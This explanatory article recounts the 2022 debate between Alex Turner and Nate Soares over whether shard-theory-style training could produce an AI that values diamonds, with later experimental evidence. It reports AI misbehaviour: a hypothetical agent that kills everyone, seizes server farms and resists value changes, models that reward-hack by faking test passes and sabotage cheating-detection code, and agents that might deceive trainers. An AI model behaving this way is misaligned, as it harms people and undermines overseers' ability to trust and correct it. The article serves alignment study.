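# Nate Soares's critique of shard theory and the diamond-alignment story

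## What was Turner's diamond story, and what was Soares replying to?

In October 2022, Alex Turner and Nate Soares disagreed over whether ordinary training methods could give a powerful AI a goal chosen in advance. Both were researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Turner had told a detailed story in which ordinary training produces an AI that values diamonds and makes a great many of them. Soares replied that the training would instil other goals, that any care for diamonds it did instil would not last once the AI examined itself, and that the story missed the point of the original problem.

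Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Soares was Executive Director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, and became its President in 2023. Both published on LessWrong, a public forum where much of the alignment field debates.

Turner and Soares use diamond only as an example of a goal for an AI. Human values are intricate and people disagree about them, so when a plan for aligning an AI fails, it is hard to tell whether the plan is flawed or nobody can say what the AI should want. Using diamond as the goal removes the second problem because diamond is a simple substance.

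### The diamond maximizer problem

The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote it up in April 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), he poses the problem of writing out, in full, a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible if run on a large enough computer. The computer may be far larger than anyone could ever build.

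He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The agent's score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that four-bonded state, so it rises with both the amount of diamond and how long the diamond lasts. Strictly, the time is a Minkowskian interval, which is relativity's measure of separation in spacetime. In symbols, U(h) = Σ τᵢ(h), where h is a history and τᵢ(h) is the interval that carbon atom i spends bonded to four other carbon atoms.

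A definition this precise avoids some familiar problems. One is edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a weird extreme that nobody had in mind. LessWrong's *Edge instantiation* illustrates it with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that the best way to score on that goal is to fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, since smaller faces leave room for more of them. Diamond should not have this problem, because the highest-scoring outcome is an enormous amount of diamond, which is what the designer wanted.

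Many problems remain because the computer is part of the physical world, so the agent has to reason about itself. It might not keep its goal once it can rewrite its own code, and the agents it builds might not share that goal. It also might not understand that destroying its own hardware would end its diamond-making. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem, after an agent that might drop an anvil on its own head. Other agents may also be able to predict its choices, which raises puzzles in decision theory that unlimited computing power does not settle.

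The difficulty Yudkowsky cared most about is ontology identification, the problem of tying a goal to an agent's model of the world when nobody knows beforehand what that model will look like. Soares had himself discussed it in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), where he imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond using an atomic model of physics and a hand-coded tool that picks out the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool may find no carbon, and every outcome the system considers likely would get the same score. The system's behavior then depends on the small probability it still assigns to universes where carbon atoms are fundamental.

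Yudkowsky also described an easier version of the problem. In it, the agent's computer is outside the world, so the agent does not need to reason about itself, and no other agent predicts what it will do. This version still requires solving ontology identification, and it was also unsolved. He concluded that the complexity of human values cannot be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

### Shard theory

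Turner approached the goal differently, using shard theory, an account of values he had developed with Quintin Pope. The alignment podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Pope as one of the leading researchers behind the theory. Shard theory began as an account of human values, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it with an example about friendship.

Suppose someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. A process called credit assignment then identifies the recent thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend the evening with the friend or to try the joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely in similar circumstances. After enough smiles, the person has a lasting pull towards friends, which is strong in some situations and absent in others. Pope and Turner call such an influence on decisions a shard. Although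 this shard came from reward, it is a pull towards friends, not a wish for the reward centre to fire.

On this view, a person's values are a collection of shards, each with its own triggers, with no master goal behind them. When several are active at once, they "bid" for plans, as Turner puts it. Each adds weight to plans that lead to outcomes it favours and takes weight from other plans. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page says that large networks may hold shards sophisticated enough to resemble parties to a negotiation, which could explain why people act against their own better judgment. A shard can also have narrower parts, or subshards. For example, the pull towards seeing a friend and the pull towards helping one may act separately.

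The theory applies to artificial networks because they too change in response to reward. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, Udell (2022) describes the programme as an attempt to explain how a learner's pattern of reinforcement relates to the values it ends up with. If the relation is regular enough, a designer could choose a pattern that produces the values they want. In his story, Turner tries to show how a designer could do this to get an AI that values diamonds.

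### The training story, step by step

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes a network that first learns from a huge stock of images, text and other data by self-supervised learning (predicting parts of the data from other parts). It then learns to control a robot by imitating recordings of people acting in simulations. Both datasets contain more diamonds than usual, and in some recordings people walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to have a diamond abstraction, an internal concept of diamond close to the human one, by the end of this stage, before it receives any reward.

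Next, the robot moves about, and its trainers reward it when it goes near a diamond. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever led to reward more likely. Many adjustments would do this, but Turner thinks the easiest is one that uses the network's existing concept of a diamond to make the robot move towards a diamond when one is in view. In his story, a diamond shard develops from this simple reflex.

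It could easily be the wrong seed. A robot that heads for gems, or for shiny things, or for objects of any kind, would collect the same reward so long as a diamond is the only thing around. So the trainers vary the scene:

- a diamond in front of the robot: reward for approaching;
- a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or a small object that is not a diamond: a penalty for approaching;
- nothing in view: no reward.

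The trainers could also inspect the network's internal features and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the others. This early in training, the agent knows nothing about the training process, so it cannot approach diamonds to deceive the trainers while really caring about shininess. Occasional mistakes by the trainers also do little harm. A stray reward might create a weak habit, such as turning around near walls, but Turner accepts this because he wants an agent with a powerful diamond shard, even if it has other shards too.

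Turner thinks this also avoids the question of what exactly counts as a diamond, because nobody writes down a definition. The agent steers towards whatever strongly activates its concept of a diamond, which means typical diamonds. If the same shard still governs the agent when it is much cleverer, the agent will steer towards futures full of typical diamonds.

An agent that likes diamonds might be content with one or two. To prevent this, the trainers offer it lotteries, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields two and a half diamonds on average, so they reward the agent for choosing it and penalise the agent for taking the certain two. Turner accepts that this may also teach the agent to care a little about reward itself.

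The training tasks then get harder, progressing from walking to a diamond, to playing simulated chess, to solving increasingly difficult mazes in the real world. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Solving mazes will create a maze-solving shard, and chess will have a lasting effect too, but the diamond shard should be strengthened most because diamonds appear in every rewarded episode and mazes in only some. The network should also keep its diamond concept as it learns more advanced ones, because decisions that rely on that concept keep earning reward. The agent also comes to value power, since gaining resources and options helps with almost any task, and, less strongly, human approval.

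At some point the agent starts to reflect. Turner expects this because the agent is still learning to predict its observations, which now depend on its actions. He compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is close by. If that person can't foresee the craving, they will wrongly predict that they will walk past the bag and out of the house. Similarly, the agent has to learn which of its shards activate in which situations, and eventually how training changes them.

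The agent now has an alignment problem of its own. More training would make it smarter but might also weaken its attachment to diamonds, which Turner calls value drift. New surroundings might give the power-seeking shard more influence, or one shard might rewrite the others. Turner argues that if the agent is still motivated mainly by diamonds, it will see that drift means fewer diamonds and will guard against it. It could set tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself, cap the strength of particular shards or block updates it dislikes. It can also read and edit its own network and test changes on a copy, which no human can do with a brain. Meanwhile, it kills everyone and takes over the world's server farms. Turner does not count this as a failure because the story is only about whether the AI ends up wanting what its trainers meant it to want.

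Its shards still get in each other's way. The pull towards seeing diamonds might send the agent off to look at some nearby stones while it misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred more far away. Had it acquired those first and looked afterwards, it would have had more diamonds and the view as well. Since a more consistent policy can serve several shards at once, the agent rewrites itself to follow one. Turner calls this step the values handshake, and it leaves the agent with a single, reflectively stable set of goals, one it would keep after examining it and being free to change it. He lists the shards he expects to take part:

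| Shard | When it is active |
|---|---|
| Diamond: acquiring them | Most situations; the dominant subshard, thanks partly to the lotteries |
| Diamond: being near them | When the agent can easily bring diamonds close |
| Diamond: seeing them | When diamonds are nearby |
| Diamond: producing them | When materials and technology are at hand |
| Power-seeking | Most situations, above all when the agent can gain options or improve its odds of survival |
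| Reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
| Games: playing and winning | Near a video game, or in the middle of one |
| Human approval (weak) | Near humans in the original training setting |

### What Turner left open and what he did not claim

Turner ended with five questions that he could not answer:

1. Is the shard theory picture broadly right?
2. How can trainers make sure that the diamond abstraction forms?
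3. How can they make sure that the diamond shard forms?
4. How can they get that shard to generalise, and to connect with the agent's model of itself, so that other shards do not remove it?
5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change in how the agent sees the world when it suddenly becomes more reflective?

The last of these questions closely resembles Yudkowsky's ontology problem. An agent that believed it was a robot may discover that it runs on scattered servers, and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would then mean to it. Turner was more hopeful about the abstraction and the shard. Both form early, so researchers could study them in existing networks. He thought the field would need a better theory of how values form to answer the fourth question. Still, he found all five more like "normal problems" than "impossible-flavored" ones.

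Turner's claims were narrower than the story's confident tone suggests. He said that he was making up details and that many would prove wrong, but he defended the general template. He also did not expect anyone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, in this way. He thought language models were a more likely route, and wrote about reinforcement learning because he was more comfortable reasoning about it. He wanted an AI that makes lots of diamonds, which is a looser aim than Yudkowsky's goal of making as many as possible. The original post allowed for this at the outset, and on 16 December 2022, two months after Soares had replied, Turner added a prominent note that the story "is not trying to get a diamond maximizer".

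### Soares's reply

"Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem" appeared on LessWrong on 13 October 2022, a week after Turner's post. It is a two-minute read by LessWrong's estimate, compared with fifteen minutes for Turner's. Soares presented it as a quick sketch of his views, which seemed better to him than saying nothing, and he praised Turner's proposal for being concrete. He meant the criticism to apply to shard theory in general, as an extension of his earlier argument that niceness is unnatural for an AI to acquire.

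Soares first objected that training centred on diamonds yields an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, while tasks hard enough to make it think will also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory well. Without great care, any diamond-like goal that did form would be a set of proxies, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones in stylised cuts or for being close to diamond. Once the agent was smart enough to reflect, the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts among all these shards, and Soares saw no argument that it would settle on diamond. Finally, he argued that MIRI had posed the diamond problem to learn how to aim a mind at any chosen target, and that Turner's plan would not teach anyone how to do this even if it worked a little.

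## Would the training produce a capable agent that values diamonds?

Soares's first objection is that Turner's training would produce either an agent that cares about diamonds but never learns to think, or one that learns to think but picks up other goals in the process.

### Where the intelligence would come from

Turner replied in the comments under Soares's post that his curriculum already required the agent to think. He said trainers could use any task with a high skill ceiling and a clear end point, and let the agent practise against itself where that helps.

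He also suggested how the agent might surpass the people it first learned to imitate. In many fields, a simple formula predicts outcomes better than experts, provided someone gives it the right inputs. A common explanation is that experts know which factors to look at, such as a patient's weight, but are bad at deciding how much each should count. A network trained by imitation might similarly have good routines for seeing, predicting and moving, but combine them poorly. Training with reward would then only need to teach the network when to use each routine.

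One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* expected the training to improve little on human imitation. Turner's trainers use a policy-gradient method, which builds no model of why the rewarded actions worked and needs enormous amounts of experience. Turner conceded the inefficiency and agreed that a different method, run in simulation, would probably reach superintelligence sooner. He had only wanted to tell some story with the right ending. His general recipe still matches practice, since the leading models of 2026 also learn first from huge datasets and then from rewards on difficult tasks.

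The other half of Soares's objection is harder to answer. Turner agreed that the agent would develop shards unrelated to diamonds, and in a note added on 25 November 2022 he wrote that it was not a major problem if some of its values were about understanding the world. But his story requires the diamond shard to stay dominant as the agent gets smarter. One reader asked what would keep the agent motivated by diamonds while it was solving mazes.

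A simplified formula makes the worry more precise. Suppose the network has no memory and just turns an observation *o* into probabilities for its possible actions:

π(o) = softmax( Σ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o) )

Here fᵢ(o) is shard *i*'s bid, a list of scores for the actions, and aᵢ(o) is how active that shard is, from 0 to 1. Softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities.

When the agent finishes a maze and receives reward, the update could improve the diamond shard's own bids inside mazes, making maze-solving one of its skills. It could also strengthen a separate maze-solving shard and leave the diamond shard idle until a diamond comes into view. Both changes would earn the same reward, and the formula favours neither. Turner answers that the agent probably knows from the start that a diamond lies at the end, so the diamond shard is already active and the update builds on it. That is plausible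 for a maze, but less so for a long task where the diamond plays no part until the end.

Another commenter questioned whether the diamond concept would last. Turner expects it to survive because decisions based on it keep earning reward. The commenter thought more effective and less human concepts might still replace it before the agent was clever enough to want to keep it. The concept would then be unprotected while the agent is learning fastest.

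### Glitter and nearness

Soares's other objection was about the diamond shard itself, because he expected the agent to acquire various proxies, including a liking for "proximity to diamond rather than presence of diamond". Turner asked why he had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". An agent that likes both glitter and diamonds may still make many diamonds. Turner counted failure to form a proper diamond shard as one of the main ways his story could go wrong, but he expected fairly simple measures to prevent it. For example, Charles Foster, who gave feedback on the post, had suggested putting a label saying "diamond" under the stone. The label should activate the network's diamond concept more strongly, and Turner expected updates to draw on whichever concepts are most active.

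John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the worry about nearness more specific in the comments on Turner's post. The trainers reward the agent for approaching diamonds but never for making them. Wentworth expected the agent to want to be near lots of diamonds, and thought it might never think of creating more. It might even come to dislike the existence of diamonds far away, which would discourage it from producing them on a large scale. He proposed rewarding the agent for increasing the amount of diamond in its surroundings instead of for approaching diamonds.

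Turner agreed that trainers could add such a reward, but he thought the agent would start making diamonds without it because the urge to acquire them would be "grabby". He said he would like to see Dyson swarms, vast arrays of collectors around a star, although nobody had rewarded him for building one. His example shows that a learned value can extend to things never rewarded, but not how to predict which things. Since Wentworth's change would take little effort, nearness looks like one of the easier proxies to train away.

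Soares has since made the general point more strongly. In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that the link between what trainers reward and what an AI ends up wanting is too complicated to predict. They mainly compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it left people with a taste for sweetness, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy.

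Shard theorists would compare AI training with human learning within a single lifetime rather than with evolution. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described their view as focusing on what the two kinds of learning have in common. In their friendship example, reward does instil the obvious value. Evolution could not make our ancestors care about genes because they had no concept of genes, whereas Turner's network has a concept of diamond before its first reward. The sucralose example is therefore weaker against his plan than against training in general. It still applies if the trainers' rewards fit some other concept better than they fit diamond.

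### Convincing fakes

Wentworth thought most of the pieces of Turner's story were right, but that it had one fatal flaw. Turner had originally written that the presence of a diamond would "perfectly classify" the situations in which approaching earns reward. Wentworth argued that human trainers make mistakes, so each update will favour a concept that matches what they actually reward, because it correctly predicts reward in cases where the concept of diamond doesn't.

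Pope doubted that a network would learn it. He argued that people do not usually end up trying to trigger their own reward circuitry, and that they learn it exists only by reading neuroscience. Working out the hidden process behind a series of rewards is difficult, and networks often just memorise exceptions. Turner added that this stage would involve only 50 to 1,000 trials, and that by then the agent would already know about diamonds but would never have seen its trainers at work.

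Wentworth partly accepted this and weakened his claim. He replied that the agent does not have to understand its trainers, because a simple pattern in their mistakes is enough. He recalled an early experiment with human feedback in which an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper appeared to be grasping it.

Turner asked for a concrete case and offered two. In one, trainers reward 99% of approaches to cut gems and 90% of approaches to uncut ones. In the other, a grumpy trainer presses the reward button slightly too rarely for five minutes. He could see no worse result than a mild preference for cut stones. Wentworth answered that both cases withhold rewards the agent deserved, which is rarely dangerous. The dangerous mistake is to reward something the trainers do not want, such as a convincing fake diamond. A network could easily have a single concept that covers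 diamonds and good fakes, since people use both in the same jewellery. Every rewarded fake strengthens "looks like a diamond" relative to "diamond", and Wentworth expected the stronger concept to guide the agent's choices when the two later conflicted.

The damage from rewarding the agent for approaching fake diamonds depends on how reward strengthens shards. In an invented case, 20 of 1,000 rewarded events involve fakes, so the proxy "looks like a diamond" fits all 1,000 events and "diamond" fits 980. If a shard's strength is proportional to the number of rewarded events it fits, the proxy shard is about 2% stronger. If the ratio between their strengths instead doubles with each event on which the two differ, the proxy shard ends up 2²⁰, or about a million, times stronger.

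Now suppose the trainers also spot 30 other fakes and penalise the agent for approaching them. Under the doubling rule, these 30 penalties more than offset the 20 mistakes, and "diamond" outweighs "looks like a diamond" by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. But a narrower concept, "good enough to fool these trainers", fits every reward and every penalty, so it still outweighs "diamond" by a factor of about a million. Better decoys remove the crude proxies but leave those the trainers cannot detect, which is why Wentworth thought penalising known fakes would only partly help.

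Nobody in the exchange established either rule. Wentworth expected a shard's strength to grow exponentially with how well it predicted the rewards. Turner objected that reinforcement learning is not prediction and that human values do not seem to work this way. He guessed that errors do damage roughly in proportion to how common they are. He also admitted that an exponential rule might make his story fail even with perfect labels, because very few shards would end up in control. Wentworth later said his argument did not depend on the exponential, because the proxy could also end up in control if training went on long enough, or if the strongest shard always determined the agent's decisions.

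Pope and Turner expected training to produce many shards rather than a single dominant one. Pope thought these shards would overlap, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond, and that the agent would end up preferring polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond. Wentworth replied that a mixture of shards need not produce a mixture of behaviour. If several similar proxies have most of the influence, they determine what the agent does, and they are likely to fail in the same situations. Turner thought that having more interests in the bargaining made it more likely that one of them would be the right one. Wentworth came to suspect that this was the central disagreement, though he still did not see why the number of shards mattered.

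In his last reply about fakes, Turner said that the agent would value both real diamonds and things that look like them, but that many other rewards would barely involve the lookalike shard, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games or searching for them in text adventures. But a diamond in a video game contains no carbon. Rewarding the agent for collecting one may weaken its interest in appearances while strengthening its interest in whatever people call a diamond, which is another proxy. Turner's reply makes it less likely that the lookalike shard would dominate, but it does not show that the dominant shard would be about the physical substance.

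### Does early learning last?

Turner's plan depends on the diamond shard forming early, before the agent can understand its training, and on later training building on it. The plan therefore needs high path dependence. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When it is high, small changes early in training can greatly affect how the finished model behaves in new situations. But if path dependence is low, the final data and the network's design largely determine that behaviour, and forming a diamond shard early has little effect.

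A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* suspected that the effect fades as networks grow. In a very large network, each update changes the individual connections only slightly, so training behaves more like a simple linear process in which the order of events matters less. Each update also strengthens everything that contributed to the reward, not just the shard that was already ahead. Very large networks might therefore maintain many explanations of their rewards at once, much as an ideal reasoner would. The commenter thought it too good to be true that real training would depart from ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs.

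The same commenter also gave two counterarguments. Larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect. A successful shard might also take over parts of the network from weaker shards, which would make it easier to strengthen further and let an early lead grow. Turner answered that seeming too good to be true doesn't make something fail, and that the agent's own behaviour determines which rewards it encounters. An agent that already heads for diamonds will collect its rewards near diamonds.

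Order could also matter for the fakes. Another commenter suggested that an agent that becomes committed to diamonds before it understands its trainers' mistakes might avoid exploiting them, because the resulting rewards would change what it wants. An agent that discovers the mistakes first would exploit them, and its values would drift. Wentworth thought that controlling one's own reinforcement was an advanced skill that the agent would learn too late. The reply was that the agent would mostly just have to keep pursuing diamonds.

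Turner did cite evidence that *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) found: neural networks learn the examples in common image and text datasets in a similar order. Stronger networks first learn the examples that weaker networks learn, then learn harder examples. This supports Turner's hope that results from small networks will carry over to larger ones. It does not settle the commenter's question, because two networks can learn things in the same order without what they learned early continuing to control what they learn later.

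### Experiments on trained systems

None of the experiments below runs Turner's curriculum, but they test whether training instils the intended goal or something that merely correlated with it during training.

The best-known example predates the exchange. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earns reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully but often went past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

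Both results support Soares's prediction that a capable agent may pursue something that only accompanied the reward. Turner's decoys are meant to prevent this problem. The CoinRun results give them some support, because the agent ignored the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in even a small share of the training levels. Turner thought that videos of these agents gave weak to moderate evidence for shard theory. Neither game included anything like a fake coin that the reward system mistook for a real one, so the results don't address Wentworth's objection.

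Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues, including Turner, then looked inside one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven channels, or groups of internal signals, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing those signals, they could partly control where the agent went.

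This is the clearest experimental support for Turner's "in addition to". The network had learned both the intended goal and a proxy, and the influence of each depended on the situation, much as shard theory describes. But the network was small and only moved through mazes. It started with no general concept of cheese and could not plan at length or examine itself, so the experiment cannot show which of two goals would prevail in a much more capable agent.

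Later work on language models is closer to Turner's setting in one respect, because the models know a great deal before anyone trains them on a particular task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The broad misalignment did not appear when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

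The researchers had trained the model to write insecure code, and it became worse in ways they had not intended. That favours Soares's view that what a system learns is hard to predict from what its trainers reinforce. The security-class version is evidence against that view, since the code was equally insecure and giving a different reason for writing it changed what the model learned. Turner's plan relies on updates drawing on concepts the network already has, and something like that seems to have happened here. The difficult part is predicting which concept an update will draw on. The researchers also trained the model by having it imitate examples, not by rewarding it.

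In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick made a test program exit early and report success when the code had not passed the tests. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

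A false pass closely resembles Wentworth's convincing fake, because the grader rewards something that looks like success and the model learns more from it than a harmless quirk. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, though the model kept cheating. So the same mistaken rewards produced quite different dispositions depending on how the model understood them. Wentworth's calculation omits this effect because it is based only on how often each concept matches the reward. The effect gives Turner's side a way to limit the damage from fakes, provided the trainers know beforehand what kind of mistake they are likely to reward.

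## Would a value for diamonds survive reflection?

Soares's third objection is that the agent may stop valuing diamonds once it examines its own goals and resolves the conflicts between them, even if training goes as Turner hopes and the agent's strongest shard is a pull towards real diamonds. Turner conceded parts of the other objections but thought he had a straightforward answer to this one.

### How reflection could remove a strong value

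Soares had made the argument more fully in *Niceness is unnatural*, published shortly before his reply to Turner. There he was answering the hope that an AI rewarded for treating others well would come to care about them, as people do. He gave four reasons for doubt:

- Kindness helped our ancestors find allies and so have more children, but a reputation for honesty could have done the same work.
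- Human kindness has many settings, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. A very different mind would probably fill them in differently.
- Empathy may depend on people modelling others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, and an AI might not work this way.
- Reflection may destroy whatever kindness the AI does acquire.

The last reason applies to diamonds as much as to kindness. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

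1. Training gives an agent goals that operate only in certain situations, and some of these goals conflict.
2. An agent that reflects will notice the conflicts and resolve them.
3. A conflict usually has more than one possible resolution, and small differences in how the agent reflects can lead to very different final goals.
4. A goal's strength before reflection does not settle whether it survives.
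5. So an agent whose strongest goal is diamonds may no longer want diamonds after it has reflected.

Soares illustrates the third step with the way people care about others. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about people out of sight as well, or might decide that nobody deserves more concern than a number on a page. Similarly, an AI might be nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera, and it could resolve the inconsistency by dropping the niceness. It could also drop a diamond shard that is active mainly near diamonds.

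For the fourth step, Soares describes a person who greatly enjoys scorning a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, the person may give up the scorn, even though the pleasure was always much stronger than the unease. He also imagines an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. It might conclude that the theory is right and replace its kindness with other ways of getting people to cooperate. Soares admits that each of these cases is implausible, but he defends the general pattern, in which a small change in how an agent reflects greatly changes what it does.

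Turner thought "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural". If shard theory is right, kindness is a predictable result of how people learn, so it is natural in the literal sense. Soares calls human kindness "very contingent" in *Niceness is unnatural*, and his examples fit that word better. "Contingent" is also less discouraging, because designers who knew which conditions kindness depends on could reproduce them.

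Turner also questioned the example of scorn. He argued that people are more likely to endorse something they often enjoy, so the strength of a pleasure is some evidence that it will survive reflection. Scorn is vulnerable because it directly opposes other strong values, such as empathy, that are active when the person reflects. In his story, no value directly opposes making diamonds. Making them uses energy that the power-seeking shard could otherwise use, but shards that only compete for resources can trade. Turner imagines a diamond shard and a staple shard dividing up the comets, with each taking the ones better suited to its product.

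This deals with the example of scorn better than the example of people out of sight. In the second example, no other value opposes caring about people. The person cares in some situations and not in others, and has to decide which response to extend.

### Turner's main reply

In Turner's story, the agent guards against value drift because drift would mean fewer diamonds, and he gave Soares the same argument in reply. Suppose the agent considers adopting a new set of goals, G. It predicts how many diamonds there would be if it adopted G and how many if it kept its present goals, and it rejects G whenever

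E[diamonds | adopt G] < E[diamonds | keep present goals]

where E stands for the expected number. Goals that ignore diamonds will almost always fail this test. Turner considered this a strong argument, though he agreed that the question needed much more serious thought, including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave.

Turner used similar reasoning against the worry that a clever agent would look for something that activates its diamond concept more strongly than any diamond does. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, he compares this to looking for whatever would most convince you that you were spending time with friends. You can foresee that you would end up daydreaming alone, so caring about your friends gives you no reason to look for it. One commenter asked how this differs from thinking long and hard about what to do, since a long enough search through plans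 will also find some that appeal to you for bad reasons. Turner was confident that there is a difference and wrote several later posts to explain it.

Turner's main argument works only under four conditions. The diamond shard has to be strong, as Turner himself said. It also has to be active while the agent is deciding what to become, not just when diamonds are available. The agent's concept of a diamond must still refer to diamonds after its model of the world changes, which Turner had listed among his open questions. Finally, the agent has to foresee how a change would affect it and act on that prediction.

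A commenter on Turner's post describes how the last condition can fail. The commenter had several times thought that opening a particular web page would change their values for the worse, and had sometimes opened it anyway. An update might also have an effect that nobody notices at first. The commenter's deliberately unrealistic example is an update that makes an agent stop pursuing diamonds whenever it sees a red object. If the agent tested the update on a copy of itself but never showed the copy anything red, it would approve the update.

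### Which shards do the reflecting?

One commenter under Soares's post doubted that the diamond shard would have much influence on reflection. The commenter expected the agent's final goals to come mostly from the one or few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking, rather than from an average of all its shards weighted by their everyday strength. A shard for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because it developed alongside the agent's planning. Other shards would be more like an urge to eat ice cream whenever you see some, which you may have for life and plan around without believing that eating ice cream is morally important. The commenter expected that many of the safety properties designers want would be urges of this kind.

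This explains how a strong value could lose to weaker ones, which Soares's objection otherwise leaves unexplained. In Turner's story, the agent has a general planning system that drafts plans and predicts their results, and the diamond shard adjusts the drafts so that they yield more diamonds. The agent therefore comes to seize server farms even though nobody ever rewarded it for doing so. But a shard that shapes plans about the outside world may still be inactive when the agent is thinking about its own goals.

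An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent has three shards, and their relative strengths vary with the situation:

| Situation | Diamond | Power | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Reflection | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

In the comments under *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner guessed that a shard's share in the final settlement is roughly proportional to its strength, provided it is strong enough for the agent to endorse. Suppose the cutoff is 0.12. If the ordinary strengths count, all three shards pass and diamond gets 60% of the final goals. If the strengths during reflection count, diamond falls below the cutoff and gets nothing, while power gets 0.50/0.90, or about 56%, and understanding gets the other 44%. If the agent averages the two rows, diamond gets 35%.

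The training history and everyday behaviour are the same in all three cases. An observer who watched the agent collect diamonds for a year would learn the first row of the table but not the second. Except near the cutoff, Turner's rule limits the damage from small differences, because a slightly weaker shard normally gets only a slightly smaller share. If the diamond shard had a strength of 0.13 during reflection instead of 0.10, and the other two shards were correspondingly weaker, it would keep 13% of the final goals instead of losing everything.

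Turner could answer that the agent would anticipate this. In ordinary situations, the diamond shard has the most influence, and the agent has learned to predict which of its shards will be active later. It might therefore postpone reflection, or fix rules in advance that protect the diamond shard. But the agent has to reflect to predict how its own values will behave, so the second row may already apply the first time it thinks about the problem.

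Another commenter under Soares's post proposed treating reflection as one more situation to train. The trainers would prompt the agent to examine itself and reward it when it concluded that it wanted more diamonds. This would raise the 0.10 in the example. The commenter thought the only open question was how much training in mazes would activate the diamond shard during reflection.

The proposal is sensible, but it gives up one of the protections in Turner's plan, which relied on the agent being too naive, early in training, to approach diamonds in order to deceive its trainers. An agent that can examine its own values may also understand that the trainers are rewarding a particular conclusion, and it could pretend to reach it. One commenter proposed training a million agents with varied rewards, studying which came closest to valuing diamonds, and repeating the process with what the experiments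 had taught. The commenter also worried about deception, since the agents that seemed better might only be better liars, and thought the plan would need reliable tools for inspecting a network's internal workings.

### From reflexes to negotiation

The theory also has a gap just before reflection begins. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* pointed out that shards start as simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and later become parties that hold beliefs and bargain with one another. Researchers had long struggled to explain how a bundle of simple habits turns into a rational agent. The commenter thought shard theory had moved this problem to the shards, each of which now has to make the same transition inside the agent's head.

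Pope and Turner do explain part of this stage in people. A baby first learns to grab juice that it can see. Later it happens to turn around, finds juice and drinks it, so it learns to turn around when it believes juice is behind it. Many such lessons add up to a crude ability to plan. Since a baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, learning also favours plans that take several shards into account. This explains how shards might come to share a planner, but not how they would agree on which of them to keep. Turner accepted that the gap was substantial, though he thought it smaller than the commenter did. He was trying to describe, in an outline of a program, how an agent made of shards would plan and reflect.

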